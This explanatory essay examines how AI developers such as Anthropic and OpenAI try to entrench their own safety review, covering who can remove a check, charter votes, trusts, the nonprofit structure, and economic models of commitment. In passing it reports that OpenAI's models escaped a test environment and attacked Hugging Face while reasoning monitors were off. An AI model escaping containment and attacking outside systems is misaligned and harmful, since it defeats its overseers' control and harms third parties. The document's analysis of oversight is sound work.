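# How AI developers try to bind themselves to their own safety review

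## Internal safety review at an AI developer and who has the power to remove it

Internal safety review is how an AI developer judges whether one of its own models may continue training, be used by its employees, or be released to customers. Employees test the model, committees weigh the results, and written rules specify the safeguards required before the model moves to the next stage. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build some of the world's most capable models, both run such reviews and publish rules for them.

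Internal safety review rules are largely voluntary. The company wrote them, employs the people who apply them, and can ordinarily rewrite the rules or reassign the people. Founders who want a strict review today may reasonably fear that they or their successors will want it less when a competitor is about to release first. Some therefore try self-binding, which means making arrangements now so that dropping a rule later is impossible, slower or harder. The usual legal means is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision, for example by requiring a larger vote or someone else's consent. How well self-binding works depends on whose agreement the company needs to remove the review.

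### Who assesses, who advises and who decides

Anthropic's review centers on its Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers publicly released models and any internally used model whose risks the company judges significantly greater than those it reported before. The company must also explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risks. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for flaws in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on what the company will train or release.

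Anthropic's board of directors normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. But the directors and the trustees must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. This exception is sensible because a company racing its competitors will find that argument the easiest to believe. However, the people who write and sign the report also largely decide which argument it rests on, and therefore whether it needs this approval.

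OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under the 2025 text, staff test models for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, in cyberattack and in improving AI itself, and they report on how well the planned safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders from several departments reads those reports and may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

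OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can review the executives' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with that nonprofit confirms the committee's authority to halt a release.

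More recent documents move the review earlier in a model's development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it was released to the public. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group was to review every deployment within its scope. The change in wording may not be deliberate, but if it is, somebody below the advisory group now chooses which cases the group sees.

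Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has anything much like an appeal process. An Anthropic employee who thinks the company is breaking its policy can report this, anonymously if necessary, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. Complaints about the officer go to at least one director. The company must investigate, and it updates the board on such reports every quarter. Anthropic also commits to showing the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, which gives them information they could use to object. OpenAI has a comparable channel for concerns about violations. But both channels are for complaints that the company has broken its rules. If an employee thinks the chief executive followed every step and still reached the wrong answer, no one has a duty to reconsider the decision, and a complaint does not by itself suspend a release.

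### What it takes to remove a check

A company can place any of these people, committees and rules at a higher or lower level of its legal structure, and that level determines who must agree to their removal.

| Where the check stands | Who must agree to remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management decision | The chief executive, or an executive below | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
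| Certificate of incorporation | The directors and a majority of the stockholder vote, or a larger share if the certificate requires one | A company's status as a public benefit corporation |
| Consent of a separate body | That body, as well as the company | The OpenAI nonprofit's approval of a change to the company's mission |
| Agreement with a public authority | The authority and the other signatory | The OpenAI nonprofit's memorandum with California's attorney general |
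| Statute | The legislature | California's law on frontier AI transparency |

In practice, most safety checks depend on several levels of authority at once, and their strength depends on the easiest way to remove or disable them. A committee established in the company's charter offers little protection if management can refuse to staff it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how easily a developer can remove the kind of arrangement at the bottom of the table. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by co-founder and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. It gave them four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike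 wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost priority to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that management had repeatedly refused its requests.

The team did research and had no part in approving releases, so disbanding it did not remove a vote from any release decision. The case shows that a public promise of a specific amount of computing power can still give nobody a right to it. OpenAI had no schedule for handing over the computing power, and management could break the promise without asking anyone outside its own ranks. Doing so led to some bad press and the loss of two senior researchers. Those were real consequences, but management could decide for itself whether to accept them.

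The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for each area of risk all reported to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber. Whether the team was disbanded matters little for the question of who can remove a check. The 2025 framework makes staffing this work leadership's job, so management could rearrange it on its own authority.

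A rule that takes a board resolution to change is one step harder to remove. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the directors approve them after consulting the trustees. OpenAI handles changes to its framework the same way it handles a release. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision. OpenAI's framework therefore sits lower in the table than Anthropic's policy, because the executives it constrains can amend it unless the board steps in.

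The same group can hold some powers that are easier to remove than others. Anthropic (2026) lists an April 2026 revision that gave the trustees the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The directors granted these rights by amending a policy and could withdraw them the same way. The trustees' power to elect directors is much harder to remove because it is in the company's charter. In practice, that power may also protect the review rights, because directors would hesitate to take something from the people who elect them.

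### Directors' duties and the public benefit corporation

Directors who vote to weaken a safety review are accountable for that vote under their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's interest or for a stated purpose. Both developers operate under Delaware law, which requires directors of an ordinary company to fulfill this duty to the company and its stockholders. Such a director has to justify an expensive safety measure as good for stockholders in the long run.

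Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interest, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit stated in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (quoted in Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*).

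The form lets directors keep a costly review but does little to make them keep one. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth) can sue over the balancing. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, 26% of the for-profit company was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so 2% was worth roughly $10 billion. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot bring this claim, though they may have others. The standard is also undemanding. Directors meet it if they were informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision.

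A charter can limit what directors may lawfully consider. OpenAI's allows them to weigh only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. California's attorney general relied on that provision when he agreed not to oppose the restructuring. However, the provision does not change who can sue as a stockholder, and a director who privately gives weight to revenue will seldom put that in the minutes.

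### Votes in the charter

The certificate of incorporation, or charter, is the founding document that a Delaware company files with the state. The directors must propose any amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it. A company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) depends on its charter. Until 2020, a PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares to become an ordinary company. The legislature repealed that rule, so a majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

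Founders who want stronger protection can add a supermajority clause to the company's charter. The clause requires a larger share of the vote to make a change, say 85%, so any group with more than 15% can block the change. Under Delaware law, changing or removing the clause requires the same supermajority, so a simple majority cannot lower the threshold first and then make the change.

Companies can also use a separate class vote. If an amendment would adversely alter the rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class vote on it separately, however few shares they have. A company can therefore give a guardian a small class of shares with the right to elect directors, and the guardian can veto amendments that would remove that right. Anthropic's Class T shares, which the trustees hold, and OpenAI's Class N shares, which the nonprofit holds, both use this approach. The drafting matters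 because Delaware courts have held that a class veto over amendments does not automatically cover a merger that rewrites the charter to the same effect. OpenAI's nonprofit accordingly has a veto over disproportionate harm to its Class N rights "by way of merger or otherwise".

How much a stockholder vote restrains the people in charge depends on who holds the votes. In Anthropic's 2026 share structure, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so that company can form an ordinary majority without any outside stockholders.

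Could the directors skip all this and simply sign a contract in which they promise to obey an outside safety body? Delaware law has long made that difficult. The board manages the company, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and directors cannot freely sign away their own judgment. In February 2024 a Delaware trial judge struck down much of an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis had given its founder vetoes over a wide range of board decisions. Many of the same vetoes would have been lawful in the charter. (The state's supreme court later reversed the judgment because the suit had come too late.)

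The legislature changed the law before the appeal was decided. Since August 2024, a Delaware company may agree with its current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, or to act only with another person's approval, even if its charter is silent on the point. Such a contract still cannot do anything that a charter could not lawfully do, and directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign it and when they decide whether to honor it. A company can now give someone a veto more easily because it doesn't need a stockholder vote, but the two parties can usually cancel the veto without a vote too. The new provision does not cover agreements with a safety organization that holds no shares.

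OpenAI's charter contains the duty to consider only the mission in safety matters. A contract between the for-profit company and the nonprofit gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in effect, the right to approve the company's safety decisions. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of any material amendment to this contract, but the contract can be amended without his signature.

### Trustees, charities and public authorities

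A veto is more secure if its holder cannot be bought out or outvoted, and developers have looked for such holders in two places.

Anthropic chose a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has a declared purpose instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it, and the statute lets the trust's founding document name those people. Morley and colleagues, who served as outside counsel for the design in 2023, explain that Anthropic named itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trust's purpose includes the long-term benefit of humanity, yet the right to sue belongs to investors and the company that the trustees help to govern. These parties might well sue trustees who were too strict, but it is harder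 to see which of them would sue trustees who did nothing. The 2023 design also let a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a failsafe for the stockholders.

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. A nonprofit has no owners who could vote to end its mission or distribute its assets to themselves. Its directors owe duties to the mission and to the public as beneficiary. A state attorney general supervises them and can sue without owning shares, whereas the purpose trust has no such public supervisor.

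The weak point is that the Foundation's board is not very separate from the for-profit company's. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring, reported in September that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the for-profit board, including the two directors OpenAI had added since the restructuring. When the for-profit company asks the Foundation for consent, mostly the same people make the request and decide on it. They have a different legal duty when they decide for the Foundation, and the attorney general can enforce it, but he would first have to learn of a breach.

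A developer can also bind itself through an agreement with a public authority, whose consent the company does not control. The memorandum between OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation and California's attorney general can be ended only if both consent in writing. While it is in force, though, the Foundation can still consent to major changes without the attorney general's approval. It must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change in the for-profit company's mission, which gives the attorney general time to object or go to court but not a veto. The Foundation also keeps its control only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board can decide to give them up, though doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require the same notice.

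A statute is the hardest safeguard for a company to remove, because the company has to persuade a legislature, though it may still write much of what the statute enforces. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and European rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI can be penalized under the California act for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but that this framework lacks several of the Preparedness Framework's commitments, including the commitment to halt development of a model that reaches the highest level of danger.

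### Catching errors and limiting the leadership

A safety review can catch errors, such as a test that missed a dangerous ability or a safeguard that fails under pressure. It can also limit the company's leadership by stopping a chief executive who has read and understood the assessment and wants to go ahead anyway. Catching errors takes skill, access and time, while limiting the leadership requires a power to refuse that the leadership cannot withdraw. A review can be very good at catching errors without having that power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, as set up in the 2025 framework, can catch errors but has no such power.

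There is a reasonable case for stopping there. If one person decides, the public knows whom to hold responsible, and advisers who cannot block a release may speak more frankly because their objections don't start fights over who sits on the committee. The Hugging Face attack also looks, from what OpenAI has released, mostly like a failure to notice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on June 27 and advised that there was no need to stop it, and the monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. Changing the company's share structure would not have turned those monitors on.

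Outside assessors are meant to help notice safety problems. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even if the assessors got all the access Von Arx wants, they would only observe, and OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model.

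A review body can also have the opposite problem, where it has the power to block a release but too little information to judge it. The SSC can halt a release, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the for-profit company. The Foundation may have such staff without having disclosed it. If it does not, the committee relies on executives for information about a model and may have to overrule those same executives.

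In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI systems can do the work of a developer's entire research staff, all developers should have internal controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on how models may be used. It says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It does plan to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for, among other things, worrying behavior by human insiders. The logs might well show that an executive had broken the rules, but someone whom that executive cannot dismiss would have to be reading them.

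## When a promise made to oneself can bind

A developer that can write and repeal its own safety rules is in much the same position as a sovereign who makes the law. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that such a sovereign is not subject to the law, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." He reasoned that a ruler who can repeal a troublesome law whenever he likes is free of it even before he repeals it.

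### Hobbes's argument applied to a company

The argument rests on three premises:

1. One person, or one assembly acting as one person, makes the laws, and nobody else can repeal them.
2. That sovereign can repeal any law at will.
3. Whoever can escape an obligation at will is not under it.

Hobbes also rejected the obvious ways to bind a sovereign to his own laws. Judges cannot hold him to a law, because he appoints them and they must read the law as he meant it. A long record of obedience doesn't bind him either, since an old custom lasts only while he stays silent about it. And whoever has the right to dissolve a body also has the right to control it, along with any control it exercises over others.

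A safety rule that rests on a board resolution fits this description closely. The directors who adopt it can repeal it at their next meeting, and management appoints the people who interpret it. Even ten years of compliance would not oblige anyone to keep complying.

The first premise is less secure for a company than for a king. A company is a single person in law, but its decisions come from directors, stockholders and executives who have different votes and want different things. Hobbes's answer was that if a king cannot legislate without Parliament, then king and Parliament together are the sovereign and can still repeal anything. Likewise, in most companies, everyone acting together can usually remove any check. But a chief executive who wants to release a model next week can't do this alone, and having to persuade someone who may refuse is a real restraint on him. Hobbes's objection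 applies again where the same people hold every vote that removal requires, as they nearly do when OpenAI's for-profit board asks the nonprofit's board for consent.

The words "at will" also matter because they imply that repeal is immediate and imposes no burden. A tenant who can end a lease on three months' notice, for example, still owes rent for those three months.

Spinoza thought that a law could bind even the king who made it. His example, which the political theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), was the kings of Persia, who could not repeal a law once they had established it. In the biblical story Spinoza relied on, King Darius signs a decree at his officials' urging, learns that it condemns his adviser Daniel, and cannot take it back because the officials insist that the law is unalterable. The story is poor evidence about Persian law, but in it other people who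 want the law kept restrain Darius.

### Putting the promise in someone else's hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described how a person might arrange that kind of restraint. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher is useless because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

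The third person collects nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling observed that such contracts mostly move the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. He suggested betting with many people, who would be hard to bring together, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. By the same reasoning, trustees with no financial stake are better holders of a veto over safety rules than a friendly investor, although they may still want to please the company or come to agree with it.

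Schelling also thought that a commitment needs precise terms. When a loosely worded commitment becomes painful to keep, everyone involved has a reason to interpret it so that nobody has broken it. A developer can escape a promise of "adequate" safeguards this way more easily than a promise to meet a set passing mark on a named test. If the penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation, outsiders must also be able to find out what the developer promised and what it did.

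A company can avoid Hobbes's objection by making its promise to another party. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explained that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because its promises would be worthless. Much of what a developer publishes about safety is closer to the promises of such a company, because the developer addresses it to members of the public, who ordinarily have no right to sue to enforce it.

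Elster's favorite example of self-binding was Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster extended the idea to politics, suggesting that voters who elect representatives for fixed terms, with no power to recall them, can be seen as protecting themselves against their own impulsiveness.

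Elster later withdrew the suggestion. In *My Most Regretted Statements* (2017), he says that no electorate ever did such a thing, and credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with correcting him: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He pointed out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

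Founders who write strict terms into a charter may likewise be restraining mostly later investors, later directors and their own successors, while keeping enough votes to undo the terms. The terms still have some value. An investor who buys shares knowing the terms has accepted them, and a member of the public may not care who is bound as long as the review survives. But a founder's claim to have bound himself is worth checking against the list of people who can vote for a change.

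*Ulysses Rebound*, a York University thesis, calls these two complaints the "non-bindingness problem" and the "binding-others problem". It disputes both, arguing that people often can't control whether they are committed. This is plainly right for a founder with a minority of the votes, who is still bound by the charter even if he regrets it.

The crew also has to decide which Ulysses to trust. In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the crew can tell. The crew's case was easy because Ulysses had told them beforehand what the song would do to him. Directors have a harder case when a chief executive asks them to drop a safety rule, because the executive may have given in to commercial pressure or may have learned that the rule is a bad one.

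### How English kings became able to borrow

England's monarchs had the problem that Hobbes described, and it cost them money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the example of James I, who borrowed nearly £100,000 in London in 1617 for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. Charles I cut the rate to 8% on his own authority, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. The early Stuart kings got most of their loans by threatening the lenders.

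A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay, and in peacetime that may be enough. North and Weingast argue that this incentive tends to fail in wartime. A ruler who may lose his throne this year cares more about the money he keeps by defaulting than about the terms on which he can borrow in ten years. An AI company that thinks the next eighteen months will decide who leads its market has a similar reason to break its safety promises and accept the damage to its reputation.

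After the Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the king needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament controlled new taxes and soon gained the right to audit the government's spending. The king could no longer dismiss a judge for displeasing him, since removal required a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts. A missed interest payment would have forced the Bank to stop its own payments, which made it hard for the government to default on old loans and still use new ones.

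Parliament had also removed two kings in about forty years and could plausibly remove another. In return for these limits, the king got a reliable tax income, which he needed to fight France. Both sides therefore did better by keeping the bargain than by breaking it, which is why North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The war with France explains why the government wanted to borrow so much, but not why people were willing to lend. Lenders may have trusted the new taxes Parliament had voted to pay the interest as much as they trusted the constitution. With only one country's experience, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

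Parliament represented people with wealth, so the people whom a default would hurt broadly had a veto over it. AI safety rules seldom give such a veto to the people whom an unsafe model would harm. Most of those people are outside the company, while the stockholders who vote on its charter would share the profits of an early release. A legislature or an attorney general comes closest to playing Parliament's role.

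Even a well-chosen trust set up to protect a safety policy needs protection itself. Levinson points out in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that citing the institution that protects a commitment doesn't fully explain why the commitment lasts, because the institution may be no harder to change than the original rule. In England, the protection for the institution came from people who would lose money or power if they let the arrangement go.

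### What it costs to remove a check

All this suggests a simple condition. An owner keeps a check as long as the gain from removing it is smaller than the total cost of removal. "Owner" here means whoever can set the removal in motion, usually the founders, the directors or the chief executive. The cost has four parts:

- **Consent:** whatever the owner must give the people whose agreement the change requires. If one of them will not agree at any price, the check holds however large the gain.
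- **Delay:** the profit the owner loses while notice periods run and people arrange votes.
- **Disclosure:** the immediate trouble that follows an announcement, such as resignations or awkward questions from customers.
- **Later punishment and lost trust:** fines, lawsuits and worse terms from people who had relied on the promise, allowing for the chance that none of this happens.

All four are zero for Hobbes's sovereign. If an owner can remove a check in several ways, the easiest one determines how hard the check is to remove.

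*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) applies a similar condition to governments that are tempted to overspend. A budget rule enforces itself only if the government would rather comply than face the punishment for a breach. The punishment must be self-enforcing too, so whoever carries it out must still want to when the time comes. For example, customers who threaten to leave over a weakened safety policy may find the next model too useful to give up. People who use a check can also be punished for using it, as OpenAI's board was in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave after it dismissed the chief executive.

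An example with invented numbers shows how a check that once held can fail. Suppose a developer's rule holds back each new model for six months of outside testing. To remove the rule, the developer must give two months' notice and win over a group of investors, who want concessions worth $40 million. Announcing the change would cost another $20 million in resignations and canceled contracts, and the later loss of trust would cost $140 million. The total is $200 million, however well the model sells. Dropping the rule would bring in six extra months of profit, minus the two months of notice.

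| Monthly profit from the model | Gain from dropping the rule (six months) | Cost of delay (two months) | Other costs | Total cost | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million | Keeps the rule |
| $30 million | $180 million | $60 million | $200 million | $260 million | Keeps the rule |
| $80 million | $480 million | $160 million | $200 million | $360 million | Removes the rule |

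The break-even point is a monthly profit of $50 million. The rule is the same in every row, and an observer who saw the developer comply in the first two cases might well have concluded that it was strong. More capable models will often be more profitable and more dangerous, so a developer is most likely to abandon a check like this when the model it covers is most dangerous.

Raising the fixed costs only moves the break-even point. If lost trust cost $340 million instead of $140 million, the owner would still remove the rule once the model earned more than $100 million a month. Delay works better because its cost grows with the profit. If the notice period were six months, removing the rule would gain the developer nothing on this model, however well it sold. But a developer that expects the problem can give notice while the model is still in training, so that the delay costs nothing. With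 the original two months' notice, this would lower the break-even point from $50 million a month to about $33 million.

The investors could ask for more than $40 million once they realize what their consent is worth to the developer. In the last row of the table, the developer could pay them up to $160 million without ending up worse off. The two sides would presumably settle on less than that, and the developer would drop the rule. Schelling called this a transfer cost rather than a real cost, because one party's payment is another's gain. To keep the rule in place no matter how profitable dropping it becomes, the developer needs a veto holder who does not want a share of the money or cannot lawfully take one.

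### Rules written before the facts are known

The same condition applies even when the owner has good reasons for removing a check, as sometimes happens. People write safety rules before they know what the models will be like. A test meant to detect help with biological weapons may turn out to measure general knowledge, or a compulsory wait may hold back a model that is safer than the one customers are using. A rule that nobody could change would preserve these mistakes, just as Darius's unalterable decree kept him from sparing Daniel the lions' den. Anthropic gave a similar kind of reason when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would leave less careful competitors to set the pace.

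People who join a company later also inherit rules they never agreed to. Stephen Holmes's *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) defends constitutions against a similar complaint by arguing that inherited procedures protect later generations' ability to deliberate. This argument is stronger for rules about how to make a decision than for rules that settle it. It would more easily justify a lasting requirement for an outside assessment before release than a test score fixed forever.

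*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models the trade-off mathematically, using the example of a person saving money. Today she decides which choices to leave open for next year. By then she will know more about how much she needs to spend, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. The model represents this temptation by having her later self give future benefits less than their proper weight, say 70 percent of it. She should fix next year's spending now if temptation is the only problem, and leave every choice open if only the new information matters.

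Only the person who made the promise will know how great her need is. If an outsider could verify it, she could write a rule with an exception for real emergencies. Without that check, her later self can pass off an ordinary wish as an emergency.

Amador and colleagues consider a person who expects to be tempted to overspend. They show that, if the likelihood of different needs meets a certain condition, her best rule is to set a minimum amount she must save and leave herself free to save more. If her need to spend turns out to be modest, she saves more than the minimum, using what she has learned about her need to decide how much. Above a certain level of need, she saves only the minimum, however great the need is, because her later self would overspend if given more room. The stronger the temptation is compared with how much real needs vary, the less choice she should leave herself. The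 same reasoning can support spending caps on governments that value spending more than their citizens do.

*A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of these results. In some basic cases, the original paper had found no use for deliberate waste, which economists call money-burning. Ambrus and Egorov showed that the best rule can include it, even when the need is greatest. The person may then spend more in an emergency but must also throw some money away, which makes a false claim of emergency less attractive.

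Developers' leaders are in a similar position. They know more than outsiders about a model and the consequences of delaying it, and they are tempted to exaggerate the case for release. The analogy supports a minimum set of safeguards that no executive can waive, with discretion over anything beyond them and perhaps an exception that is burdensome to use. It also gives people who worry that safety rules are too rigid a reason to want outside assessors. If assessors can verify that an emergency is real, the developer can write an exception for it without inviting abuse.

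Amador and colleagues assume that the person will obey whatever rule she has chosen. Halac and Yared (2022) drop that assumption in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*. In their model, a government can always break its budget rule, and there is a limit to how severely it can be punished. If the probabilities of different shocks meet a certain condition, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any violation.

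If penalties are weak and severe shocks are rare, a government does best to set a limit that it will break in a severe shock, accepting the penalty. If severe shocks are common, this is no longer best, which implies choosing a looser limit that the government will keep. A developer whose commercial stake rises with every model looks more like the case with common shocks. It might do better with a modest minimum that it would still respect when the stake is $80 million a month than with a strict rule that it adopted when the stake was $10 million and will abandon. The modest minimum helps only if it is enough to make the model safe, which the economics cannot determine.

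## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors and can be overridden

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give power over its board to people who gain nothing when the company drops a safety rule that costs it money. The company's early investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the design, and the Trust then replaced the committee.

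Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created the trust. A company's stockholders elect its directors and can remove or sue them, and directors are often paid in shares, so they tend to put stockholders first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic lets its directors weigh other people's interests, but those people cannot dismiss a director who ignores them. Anthropic thought AI might do great harm to people who had never bought anything from it or signed a contract with it. It therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors to account on the public's behalf.

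### The shares and the people who hold them

When Anthropic completed its Series C investment round in May 2023, it amended its charter to create the Class T shares and gave them all to the Trust. The shares are few and worth very little as an investment, but they let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. In the same round, Anthropic also created a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill.

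The trust is designed to have five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as administrative trustee, a narrow role that keeps the trust under Delaware law. The voting trustees own no Anthropic shares and get no share of its profits, and the company pays them only for their time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026).

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose theirs. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but they make the choice themselves.

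Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider whether each of them should stay. This makes it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest or become too friendly with management. But a lone dissenter also has to win over the other trustees every year, possibly just after they have heard the chief executive's opinion of that person.

A separate agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are reasonable, but the trustees still depend on Anthropic to learn what they should ask about.

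The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. The only notice requirement with public terms covers a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half of the total vote. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days to intervene before such a deal. That might be enough time to call the directors or hire a lawyer, but it is very little time to find and elect new directors. A buyer could also acquire 49% of the votes without triggering the clause.

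### From one director to a majority

In 2023 Anthropic's board had five seats. The Trust was to elect one director at first, then two, and finally three, a majority. Anthropic argued that a young company works best when few parties have a say, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested structure.

The charter tied the last step to a "Final Phase-In Date." According to a reader's comment quoting the clause under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post about the charter, this was the earlier of May 24, 2027, and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly. The Trust gained the right to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November, the latter two and a half years before the charter's latest possible date.

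### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees can only elect and remove directors; they do not run Anthropic. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to keep making the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday business. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, although the directors can. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms this limit on the trustees from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its public share offering.

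The trustees also cannot order the company to stop training or releasing a model, except that Anthropic's current policy lets them withhold approval from some Risk Reports. If they learned that a model due out next week was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to step in, or replace enough of them to change the board's position. The board would then have to overrule the chief executive. This would probably take longer than a week. The trustees might also learn of the danger too late to start, because the board normally hears about a release decision only after the executives have made it.

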